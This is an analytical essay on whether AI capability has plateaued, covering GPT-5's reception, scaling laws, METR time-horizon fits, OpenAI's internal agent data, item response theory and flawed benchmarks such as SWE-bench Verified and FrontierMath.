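# Apparent plateaus in AI capability: real limits, limits of measurement, and diminishing usefulness

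## What a plateau is, and four ways to seem to have one

A plateau in AI capability is a period in which newer models can do no more than the models before them. Capability means what a model can do when someone uses it well, such as proving a theorem, repairing a large program, or summarising a case file without inventing anything. Researchers can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from performance, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The simplest benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025.

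Most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, which come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a new frontier model scores about the same as the last one, or its users are unimpressed, people start saying that AI has stopped improving. They may be right, but scores can also stay flat, or users remain unimpressed, while models keep improving, and this can happen for more than one reason.

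### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each startled people who followed the field, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had led them to expect another jump. Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* called GPT-5 "just fine", slightly better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. Tangermann's *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6* called the launch "a bit of a dud". Yet Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, written the same month, described the new models as clearly superior to OpenAI's older ones at coding, creative writing and other tasks. It also reported that the company was facing the largest user backlash in its history.

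Much of that backlash had nothing to do with what the model could do. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o and other older models from its consumer apps on launch day, and Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, identified this as the biggest complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to get GPT-4o back. Evans (2025) attributed the disappointment partly to the name: the model continued two or three years of steady, incremental improvement, but OpenAI had called it 5 rather than something like 4.6, after much talk of superintelligence. The petition reflects users' habits and the tone they preferred, and the disappointment reflects what people had expected, so neither is much use as evidence about capability.

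Those complaints aside, the question of how much better GPT-5 was than earlier models has at least four plausible answers.

1. Capability had more or less stopped rising: a true plateau. Newport asked whether the AI of 2025 was about as good as it would be for a while, and quoted the critic Gary Marcus, who said he did not hear many companies calling 2025 models a lot more useful than 2024 ones.
2. The tests had run out of room: a test ceiling. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, went through the results and found GPT-5 in the same range as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and ahead on a research benchmark by less than the margin of error. Scores bunch like that when most of the hard questions are used up.
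3. The judges could not see the difference. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, GPT-5 took first place by a slight edge. Wildeford thought little of this either way, because the voters, he argued, can no longer tell a good model from a great one.
4. The improvement was real but worth little: flattening value. For many uses, Wildeford wrote, models were already smart enough, and speed, cost and reliability held customers back more than intelligence did.

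Each of these explanations fits some of the facts poorly. If the judges were too limited to see progress, it is hard to explain why Daniel Litt, a professional mathematician who tests models, noticed no improvement in his mathematical work, as Wildeford reports. A test ceiling does not explain why GPT-5 scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. That result bears on OpenAI's place among its rivals, though, and the frontier can move without OpenAI leading it. A true plateau fits badly with GPT-5's advance on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and with its time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can finish, which was about where the trend predicted. And if extra capability was worth so little, it is a bit odd that revenue from OpenAI's service for developers roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch. That figure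 comes from Altman, and curiosity or price could account for some of the increase.

At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said in the episode's most quoted line that the models had "already saturated the chat use case" and were not going to get much better. Crouse (2025), in *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6*, took him to be acknowledging that chatbot capability may have plateaued. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) gives the context, which changes the meaning of the remark a good deal. Before the line about chat, Altman rejected the idea that progress was hitting a wall and said that the models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". After it, he said that they had passed the Turing test, an old proposal to judge machines by whether a person can tell them from a human in conversation.

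Altman was claiming that the models' capability was still rising while their usefulness in a chat window had levelled off. Both can be true, though the press coverage mostly conflated them. The Turing test remark complicates this slightly, since a judge who cannot tell two speakers apart may just be bad at detecting the difference. At the same dinner, Altman also defended plans to spend trillions of dollars on data centers, so his word alone is weak evidence that the models kept improving.

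### Capability, score and value

Let *c* be a model's capability at some kind of work. It changes as new models appear. Someone tests the model and gets a score *s*, and someone else uses it and gets a value *u*, such as hours saved or money earned.

*s* = *f*(*c*) + noise

*u* = *g*(*c*)

Here *f* is the curve that turns capability into a score on one test, and *g* is the curve that turns capability into value for one user. If a newer model has slightly more capability, by an amount Δ*c*, the score rises by about *f*′(*c*) × Δ*c*, where *f*′(*c*) is the slope of *f* at *c*. The value rises by about *g*′(*c*) × Δ*c*. Either product is zero if the slope is zero or if Δ*c* is zero. So a flat score shows that capability is flat only if *f* still slopes upward at current models' level of capability, and flat value shows it only if *g* does.

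In a true plateau, Δ*c* is zero. At a test ceiling, *f* is flat. A limit in the judges works like a test ceiling, because a person who compares two answers is also turning capability into a kind of score, and that curve goes flat where the person can no longer tell which answer is better. In the case of flattening value, *g* is flat.

Suppose a test has 500 equally hard questions, and the chance of a right answer rises with capability along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. A model whose capability matches the difficulty of the questions gets 50%. One more unit of capability raises its score to 73%, an obvious gain. For a model that starts four units above the questions, the same extra unit raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. That is a gain of about six questions, while the ordinary 95% margin for noise is about seven if the two runs are independent, so a careful reader of the leaderboard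 would treat the two scores as tied.

The user may not call it a tie, because over the same step errors fall from about 18 to about 7 per thousand answers. A firm whose staff check each answer anyway will hardly notice, but the drop might matter a great deal to a firm that wants to leave the model running unattended. So *f* and *g* can flatten at different places, and *g* varies between users.

Bunched scores are also ambiguous when they are far below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues use "saturation" only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the test's ceiling. They call bunching at lower scores stagnation, and list several possible causes: a real limit in the models, noise, an insensitive test, or faults in the test itself. They found high or very high values of their saturation index on 29 of 60 benchmarks. However, the index measures how closely the top five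 models bunch relative to the noise, so it can be high on a test that every model does badly on. The result shows that the leading models are hard to rank on about half the benchmarks, without identifying the cause.

The equations make two simplifications that matter later. One is that they treat *f* as fixed, when in practice it changes. Models can memorise test answers that have leaked into their training data. Wildeford adds that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions, works best on tasks with checkable answers, the same kind that benchmarks use. Both effects raise *s* faster than *c*, so they can hide a plateau, just as a ceiling can create the appearance of one. The score also depends on the software that testers wrap around the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with one wrapper and 70.3% with another, according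 to figures from the test's makers reproduced in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The other simplification is treating *c* as a single number. Each kind of work should have its own *c*, since they need not move together. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found that some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Somebody who works with contracts and somebody who works with proofs could therefore disagree about whether there is a plateau and both be right.

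### Plateau, slowdown and diminishing returns

People use "plateau" for three claims that have different consequences.

A true plateau means that no newer model is better than the older ones, even on tests able to show a difference. A slowdown means that each new model is still better, but by less per year. Saying "by less" assumes a scale with equal units, and it is not obvious that AI has one. Diminishing returns to inputs means that each further step in capability takes more computing power, data or money than the step before.

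Diminishing returns do not imply a slowdown. Suppose capability rises by one unit each time developers multiply their computing power by ten, which is a case of severely diminishing returns. If they multiply it by ten every year, capability still rises by one unit a year. If they can only triple it each year, the yearly gain drops to about half a unit, which is a slowdown. If they stop adding computing power and nothing else improves, capability stops rising. So diminishing returns are mostly a reason to worry about what happens when the inputs can no longer grow so fast, and they don't show whether progress is slowing now.

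Newport's essay contains all three claims. The title and central question suggest a true plateau. The history he gives is one of diminishing returns. Pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, but some time after GPT-4 companies found that scaling it up further brought smaller gains. His conclusion is closer to a slowdown, because he grants that later refinements (post-training) can lead to incrementally better products, though without the large leaps. Wildeford starts from much the same facts about pretraining but reaches a different view. He counts four ways to improve a model: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting the model compute for longer before it answers, and giving it better tools. He compares them to the stages of a rocket, the first of which may be spent while the others still burn.

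The same confusion can arise with newer methods. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more copies of a model in parallel brings gains that diminish quickly on harder problems and may even run out. The host of the blog that carried the essay called the argument interesting but was unsure how much it mattered while the underlying models kept improving so steadily. Both can be right, because the return to a single input can diminish while total capability keeps growing.

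### Why the question keeps coming back

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a safety threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The timing of the company's security measures therefore depends partly on the measured rate of progress. Investors and forecasters rely on similar measurements. Investing Altman's trillions makes sense only if AI capability keeps rising, and Wildeford left his median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) at 2033 because GPT-5 was on trend.

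The apparent plateaus of 2024 and 2025 are now in the past. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a METR estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, only two months after the GPT-5 launch, as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate covers one company and uses a single index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. It also relies heavily on tasks that are easy to score, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real research task that AI completes reliably grew far more slowly between June and October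 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. That dispute is about how fast AI is improving and on what kind of work, not about whether it has plateaued, which was the worry in August 2025.

The worry returns whenever a model nears the maximum score on a test or disappoints on release, and GPT-6.2 Astra did both in November 2026. Most of the feedback that thezvi collected was negative, and he wrote that people now feel they mostly have enough artificial intelligence. Every, a company whose 30-person team tries models on its real work before release, reported that nobody there who tried Astra had switched back to it. Some people with very hard problems had a different experience. One had spent two months on a mathematics project with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and said that Astra got it finished.

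## The case that capability itself has levelled off

Critics have announced a plateau in language models about once a year since 2024, on different grounds each time. The early warnings relied on benchmark scores and talk from inside the companies. Later ones relied on the mathematics of training, curves fitted to METR's time horizons and, since September 2026, OpenAI's records of its own research.

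### Warnings in 2024 and 2025

In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024), Marcus plotted the scores of successive OpenAI models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores rose sharply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but hardly rose from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later. Marcus acknowledged that a model at 85% has little room to improve, because the practical maximum might be 95%. He doubted that the models had reached that maximum, but he also looked at a test with more room for improvement, the New York Times word puzzle Connections. He guessed that bright people score 90% or more on it, and the models scored far lower. Scores on this test also rose sharply with GPT-4 and only modestly with GPT-4 Turbo. He added that five to seven recent models had matched GPT-4 and none had clearly surpassed it.

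This describes spring 2024 fairly well, and the Connections result is a decent answer to the worry about ceilings. But GPT-3 came out fifteen months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 nearly three years after GPT-3, so thirteen quiet months were weak evidence that capability had levelled off. Five months after Marcus's post, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

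Late in 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who had recently left, gave a similar warning. He told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the company's models had plateaued, as Futurism reported. In his view the age of scaling was over, and "everyone is looking for the next thing". The Information had just reported that the improvements between OpenAI's flagship models were getting smaller. But Sutskever's claim was only about adding more data and computing. By then o1-preview was already on the market, and it turned out to be at least one of the next things. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) themselves suspect a plateau, but in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* they call the progress on benchmarks since o1 "startling".

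By August 2025 Newport had extended the pessimistic account to o1 and its successors. He compared pretraining to building a car (GPT-3 was a sedan, GPT-4 a sports car) and post-training to tuning an existing one, so he expected no more large leaps from post-training. *A Bear Case*, an essay from before GPT-5 whose author accepts the scaling laws, predicted more specifically that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to check, and that even GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring small conveniences and meaningless benchmark gains.

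That prediction has been more accurate about the kind of work that would improve than about the size of the gains. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. That result is hard to dismiss as a meaningless benchmark gain. But the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so it is also about as easy to verify as intellectual work gets.

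### The power law

The theoretical argument for a plateau starts from test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that loss falls as a small power of the computing *C* that goes into training:

*L* = *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ

With α = 0.05, ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing.

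The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in January 2025 how poor this return is. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, the computing needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, while computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord remarked that in most other areas of life, people would expect a perceptible improvement for 70 times the resources. OpenAI's o1 followed the same pattern. Its launch chart showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line against computing on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing by the same factor.

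(The factor of 70 also bears on Marcus's plot. He suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5. If it was a revision of GPT-4 without another 70-fold step behind it, a small gain is what the power law would predict.)

A later estimate of the law puts α at 0.155, which suggests faster improvement, but it adds a floor of 1.7, below which no amount of computing can lower the loss. By that formula, a training run of GPT-4's size, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, gets within 0.13 of the floor. Someone who equates capability with loss should therefore conclude that little improvement remains.

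Ord did not conclude that progress had stopped. He estimated that effective computing grows about twelvefold a year, fourfold from bigger training runs and threefold from better algorithms. With α = 0.05, that growth cuts loss by about 12% a year while it lasts. He objected to the cost of each gain, but allowed that the financial returns might still justify it.

In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern proposes using the phrase more strictly, to mean results worse than the known power laws predict. This seems right. The formula has included diminishing returns since GPT-2, so only a training run with a higher loss than predicted would have been news in 2024. Outsiders have seldom had the figures to check. In November 2026 OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity (the exponential of the loss) had improved over time and, as Zvi notes, called on other companies to do the same. Passing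 Gwern's test requires knowing the amount of computing behind each point as well as seeing continued improvement.

The power law also accounts only for computing. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a Noahpinion post, quotes METR's finding that the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI's own contribution to the research, though it relied on data that is not public. The post also summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up while each unit of progress requires more research spending.

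### What a large budget buys

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, took the power law to a surprising conclusion. They compared a "meek" developer, whose training budget stays at $1,000, with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so effective computing grows 3.92-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second. After *t* years the rich developer's lead in loss is

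Δ*L* = *A*(3.92ᵗ*C*₀)⁻ᵅ − *A*(14ᵗ*C*₀)⁻ᵅ

where *C*₀ is the computing that $1,000 bought at the start. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the lead has to shrink eventually too. With α = 0.155 it peaks after a little over three years. After ten years the rich developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek one, for a lead less than half of what it was at the peak. With the smaller exponent from older scaling laws, the peak comes at about ten years instead.

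Gundlach and colleagues admit that the evidence for this from actual models is thin. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (word fragments), the gap to the best model on a harder version of MMLU had narrowed, but when they grouped models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also restrict the argument to models that learn a fixed body of human text, and are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning or AI-generated data. This is a large exception, given how companies have trained models since o1.

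A small lead in loss may still be detectable from a short text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an ideal observer would need about 2.65/Δ*L* tokens to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error, where Δ*L* is the difference in their loss. They find it reassuring that this number rises as the lead shrinks, but even at a lead of 0.001 it is only about 2,650 tokens, or a few pages.

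A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT group, showed how much the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. It proved that the gap between developers with large and small budgets eventually closes on any score with an upper limit. If the score has no upper limit and grows fairly regularly, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow.

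The length of task that a model can finish is a score with no upper limit. If a task has *n* steps and each fails independently with probability ε, the model completes the whole task half the time when *n* is about 0.69/ε. That is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. On the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes around 90 times the computing. After a few halvings, a chart of error rates looks like a plateau because the line is almost at zero, but a chart of task length for the same training runs still shows a doubling with each halving.

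Real steps are not independent, and a model that notices its own mistakes can do better than this. However, Fogelson and colleagues cite work by Ord that found sharply diminishing returns in task length when a model is only given more computing power to answer with. The power law is still a poor basis for predicting a plateau, because it describes loss, which matters to users only as it affects what the model can do.

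### An S-curve through METR's data

A time horizon has no maximum, so a levelling-off in METR's data would mean more than one on MMLU. METR's original study found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and a straight line through their logarithms fitted very well (*R*² = 0.98). In February 2026 Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art and fitted an S-shaped curve to their horizons instead:

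*h*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *K* is the ceiling and *t*₀ is the inflection point, where growth begins to slow and the curve reaches half of *K*. They put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. METR had tried a similar curve and got an inflection far in the future.

They also fitted a more elaborate version, in which a model's horizon is the product of a base capability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. This roughly formalises Newport's account. The base curve has its inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026, after which progress stops unless there is another breakthrough of comparable size. Ge and colleagues offer all this as an alternative to exponential growth and consider both plausible.

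Any such fit has difficulty estimating the ceiling, *K*. Well before the inflection, the formula reduces to *K*e^(−*rt*₀) × e^(*rt*), a plain exponential, and the data can determine only the product *K*e^(−*rt*₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. When a pure exponential would read 60 minutes, a curve with a ceiling of 20 hours reads 57 minutes, and one with a ceiling of 200 hours reads just under 60. Nobody could tell those apart in a scatter of 15 models. Only models near or beyond the bend carry much information about the ceiling, and just three of the 15 came out after 6 June 2025.

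The two fits also minimise different errors. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself. This gives the early models, which have short horizons, almost no weight, so the curve mostly describes the fourteen months from o1-preview to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its squared error is much smaller than that of METR's exponential (27 against 340), but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair because METR was not trying to minimise squared error in the horizon itself.

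Later models exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, and METR's table of January 2026 gave it a horizon of 214 minutes. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so if it passes through GPT-5's result, its ceiling can't be much above seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring. These measurements come from a newer set of tasks than the one Ge and colleagues used, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, but neither caveat is likely to make the results consistent with a seven-hour ceiling.

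The two-part version has not been refuted, partly because it has not yet been tested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this version's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only after that, while METR's published plot ends with Mythos in May. The two statisticians re-estimated the horizons with more flexible methods and did not dispute the exponential growth up to that point.

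### Fifteen minutes at OpenAI

The best current evidence for a plateau comes from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) charted how often coding agents succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them between January and July, grouped by how long a person would have needed. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read from the chart that agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time even on tasks of less than 15 minutes. By Naam's reading, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes over the seven months as a whole, and about the same in July.

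If agents had been improving quickly at this work, July's result should have been well above the average. Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks in METR's benchmark. Yet on the measure taken from real work, which has no obvious ceiling, the leading company's models seemed not to improve for half a year.

But the chart draws on researchers' own sessions with the agents, not a fixed set of tasks. An AI classifier estimated how long a person would have taken and judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. The success rate therefore depends on what researchers ask for as well as what the agents can do, and OpenAI reports that researchers assigned longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

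Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two ten-minute tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose that in January 90% of the short tasks are easy, and agents succeed at 85% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 80%. By July agents succeed at 92% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, but a third of the short tasks are hard. The overall rate is still 80%, even though agents have improved a lot on both kinds of task. OpenAI does say that success rates generally rose from January to July at several task lengths. Naam's figure counts only unaided successes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

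Some requests may also be impossible as stated, an objection Naam lists against his own argument in a later post. If a tenth of requests are impossible, agents have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and the chart has a ceiling after all. Other biases would make agents look better than they are. For example, researchers presumably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to botch, which would raise the success rate in every month.

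One finding makes Naam's reading harder to dismiss. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, the difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If research tasks behave similarly, the success rate changes little with task length around 15 minutes, so a small change in success can greatly shift the length at which it crosses 80%. That would make the 15-minute figure imprecise, but it would also mean that even a modest improvement, on an unchanged mix of tasks, should have pushed the horizon well past 15 minutes. Either unaided agents improved very little on such work or the work got harder, and the second explanation is quite believable given what OpenAI reports about delegation.

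Naam does not claim a plateau. He expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but argues against the idea that it will soon improve itself explosively. In his November 2026 update, he puts horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores at 33 times what OpenAI observed internally for the same models, and 41 times what Google observed. The large gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's is relevant to his argument, but it concerns the level of capability on messy work and doesn't directly show whether capability is still rising. OpenAI's horizon does grow in the update, if slowly. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt about this trend by rerunning a fixed sample of January's requests on each later model.

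## How a test stops registering improvement near its maximum score

A fixed sample of January's requests would hold the difficulty steady, but once agents completed nearly all of them, a much better agent could score only slightly higher. The same happens to every benchmark that models learn to do well on. Psychologists who study human exams worked out the mathematics of this decades ago, and it can be used to estimate fairly exactly how much models can improve with little change in a nearly perfect score.

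### Equal steps in ability, unequal steps in score

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from a record of who got what right. In its simplest version, each test-taker has a single number for ability and each question (or item) has a single number for difficulty. Only the gap between the two affects the chance of a right answer:

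P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of a right answer is one half. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7. To use the formula, a researcher collects the right and wrong answers of many models and has a computer search for the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty does not change the predictions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, also relies on item response theory.

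Take a test on which every question has difficulty 0, and six models that are each one unit more able than the last.

| Ability | Expected score | Gain over the previous model | Information per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 0.10 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 0.045 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 3 points | 0.018 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 point | 0.007 |

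On a chart, these scores rise steeply and then level off, although every model improves on the one before it by the same amount. (The steps are equal on the scale that the formula defines, and whether such a scale can be trusted is a separate question.)

### How many questions it takes to see a difference

Scores near 100% are also less noisy, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gains. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, the slope of the curve and the variance of a single answer both equal *p*(1 − *p*). Going from ability 0 to ability 4 cuts both about fourteenfold, from 0.25 to 0.018. The gain from a small improvement shrinks by the same factor, but noise is the square root of variance, so it shrinks less than fourfold.

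Statisticians call *p*(1 − *p*) the information a question carries about ability. It is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly (*p* = 0.5). A tester needs about fourteen times as many questions to measure a model at ability 4 as precisely as one at ability 0. With 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 0.18 units for the weaker model and 0.66 for the stronger one.

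Now suppose that the tester wants to tell two models apart, and gives each of them *n* questions of its own. For the expected gap to reach the usual 95% threshold, the number of questions has to be

*n* = 1.96² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

It takes about 32 questions per model to tell a score of 50% from one of 73%, but about 730 to tell 98.2% from 99.3%, even though both gaps represent the same one-unit difference in ability. At these question counts, the observed gap would pass the threshold only about half the time. A tester who wants to detect the difference four times in five needs roughly twice as many questions.

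A few bad questions make the models much harder to tell apart. If the answer key marks right answers wrong on 5% of the questions, the two scores drop to 93.3% and 94.4%. The gap is still about one point, but scores near 94% vary more by chance than scores near 99%, so telling the models apart takes about 3,900 questions per model.

A tester needs fewer questions when both models answer the same ones, because a question that both fail adds nothing to the difference between their scores. In this example, both models fail every faulty question, so the faults mostly cancel out, and about 770 shared questions give as precise a comparison as 3,900 separate ones. On real tests, models also tend to fail the same hard questions, which further reduces the number needed. The tester can't make this correction from leaderboard totals alone, because it requires each model's result on every question.

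Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so their scores flatten more gradually than the table suggests. Suppose that 50 of a test's 500 questions have difficulty 5 and the rest have difficulty 0. When a model goes from ability 4 to ability 5, it gains about 12 marks on the 50 hard questions and only 5 on the other 450, so the test still registers the improvement, but mainly through a tenth of its questions.

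Researchers who fit item response models to benchmarks find a similar pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Many of the questions contribute little because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) adds a discrimination parameter, *a*, which measures how sharply the chance of success on a question rises with ability. The question's information is then *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), and on several safety benchmarks a small minority of questions with high discrimination supply most of the information. According to *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), the share of questions with almost no information is largest for the weakest and strongest models. However, some of this loss of information comes from treating each estimated difficulty as exact, and it largely disappears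 when the calculation allows for uncertainty about difficulty.

A tester can make better use of a benchmark by choosing questions to suit each model, as some computerised school exams do for each pupil. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this on six language models at successive points in their training. After each answer, their method re-estimated the model's ability and chose the remaining question that was most informative at that level. They checked how consistently measured performance rose during training, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if performance never falls. With only ten questions per benchmark, the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an existing way of choosing questions. But these benchmarks still had questions hard enough for the models tested. The method would not help if a frontier model found even the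 hardest question easy, because no remaining question would be informative.

### Wrong answer keys and unfair tests

Faulty questions also lower the maximum score. An extended version of the formula gives each question an upper limit, *d*, which is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would be marked correct. A sound question has a *d* near 1, and one with a wrong answer key has a *d* near 0. The test's maximum score is the average of *d* over its questions, so 80% might be mediocre on one benchmark and close to the maximum on another.

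As models improve, they solve more of the sound questions, so faulty ones make up a growing share of their remaining errors. OpenAI found this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. The model is given a description of a problem and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test caused the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these problems had material flaws.

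The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a hidden test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One such test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions crashed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the problem description didn't ask for. One task described a single bug, for example, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

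About 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, are flawed. If no legitimate solution could pass any of them, the maximum score would be around 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. This estimate is rough because a model can occasionally guess the missing detail, and the problems OpenAI did not audit may also be flawed. Still, the lower maximum explains much of the apparent slowdown without assuming that the models had reached a limit.

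Models can also get past such a ceiling by recalling material about the tasks from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. So flawed tests were hiding progress on this benchmark, and leaked solutions were also making models look more capable than they were. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

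OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, are also broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, found that the most common fault was lenient tests, many of which barely checked the required function. Lenient tests raise scores and make a benchmark less sensitive, because weaker models pass too.

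Careful vetting doesn't reliably prevent these flaws. SWE-bench Verified was made by cleaning up an older benchmark, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 candidate problems. Expert mathematicians peer-reviewed FrontierMath, the advanced mathematics benchmark on which GPT-5 had done well in 2025. Its maker, the research institute Epoch AI, had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. By 11 May 2026, a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42% after human checking. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

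If a fatal error means that a correct solution gets no mark, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about two thirds on the old version. According to Epoch's posts in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. That makes sense if the errors affected all models about equally, so stable rankings are not evidence that the maximum score was attainable. The faulty version could have badly misled someone looking for a plateau, even if it did little harm to someone who only wanted to know which model was best.

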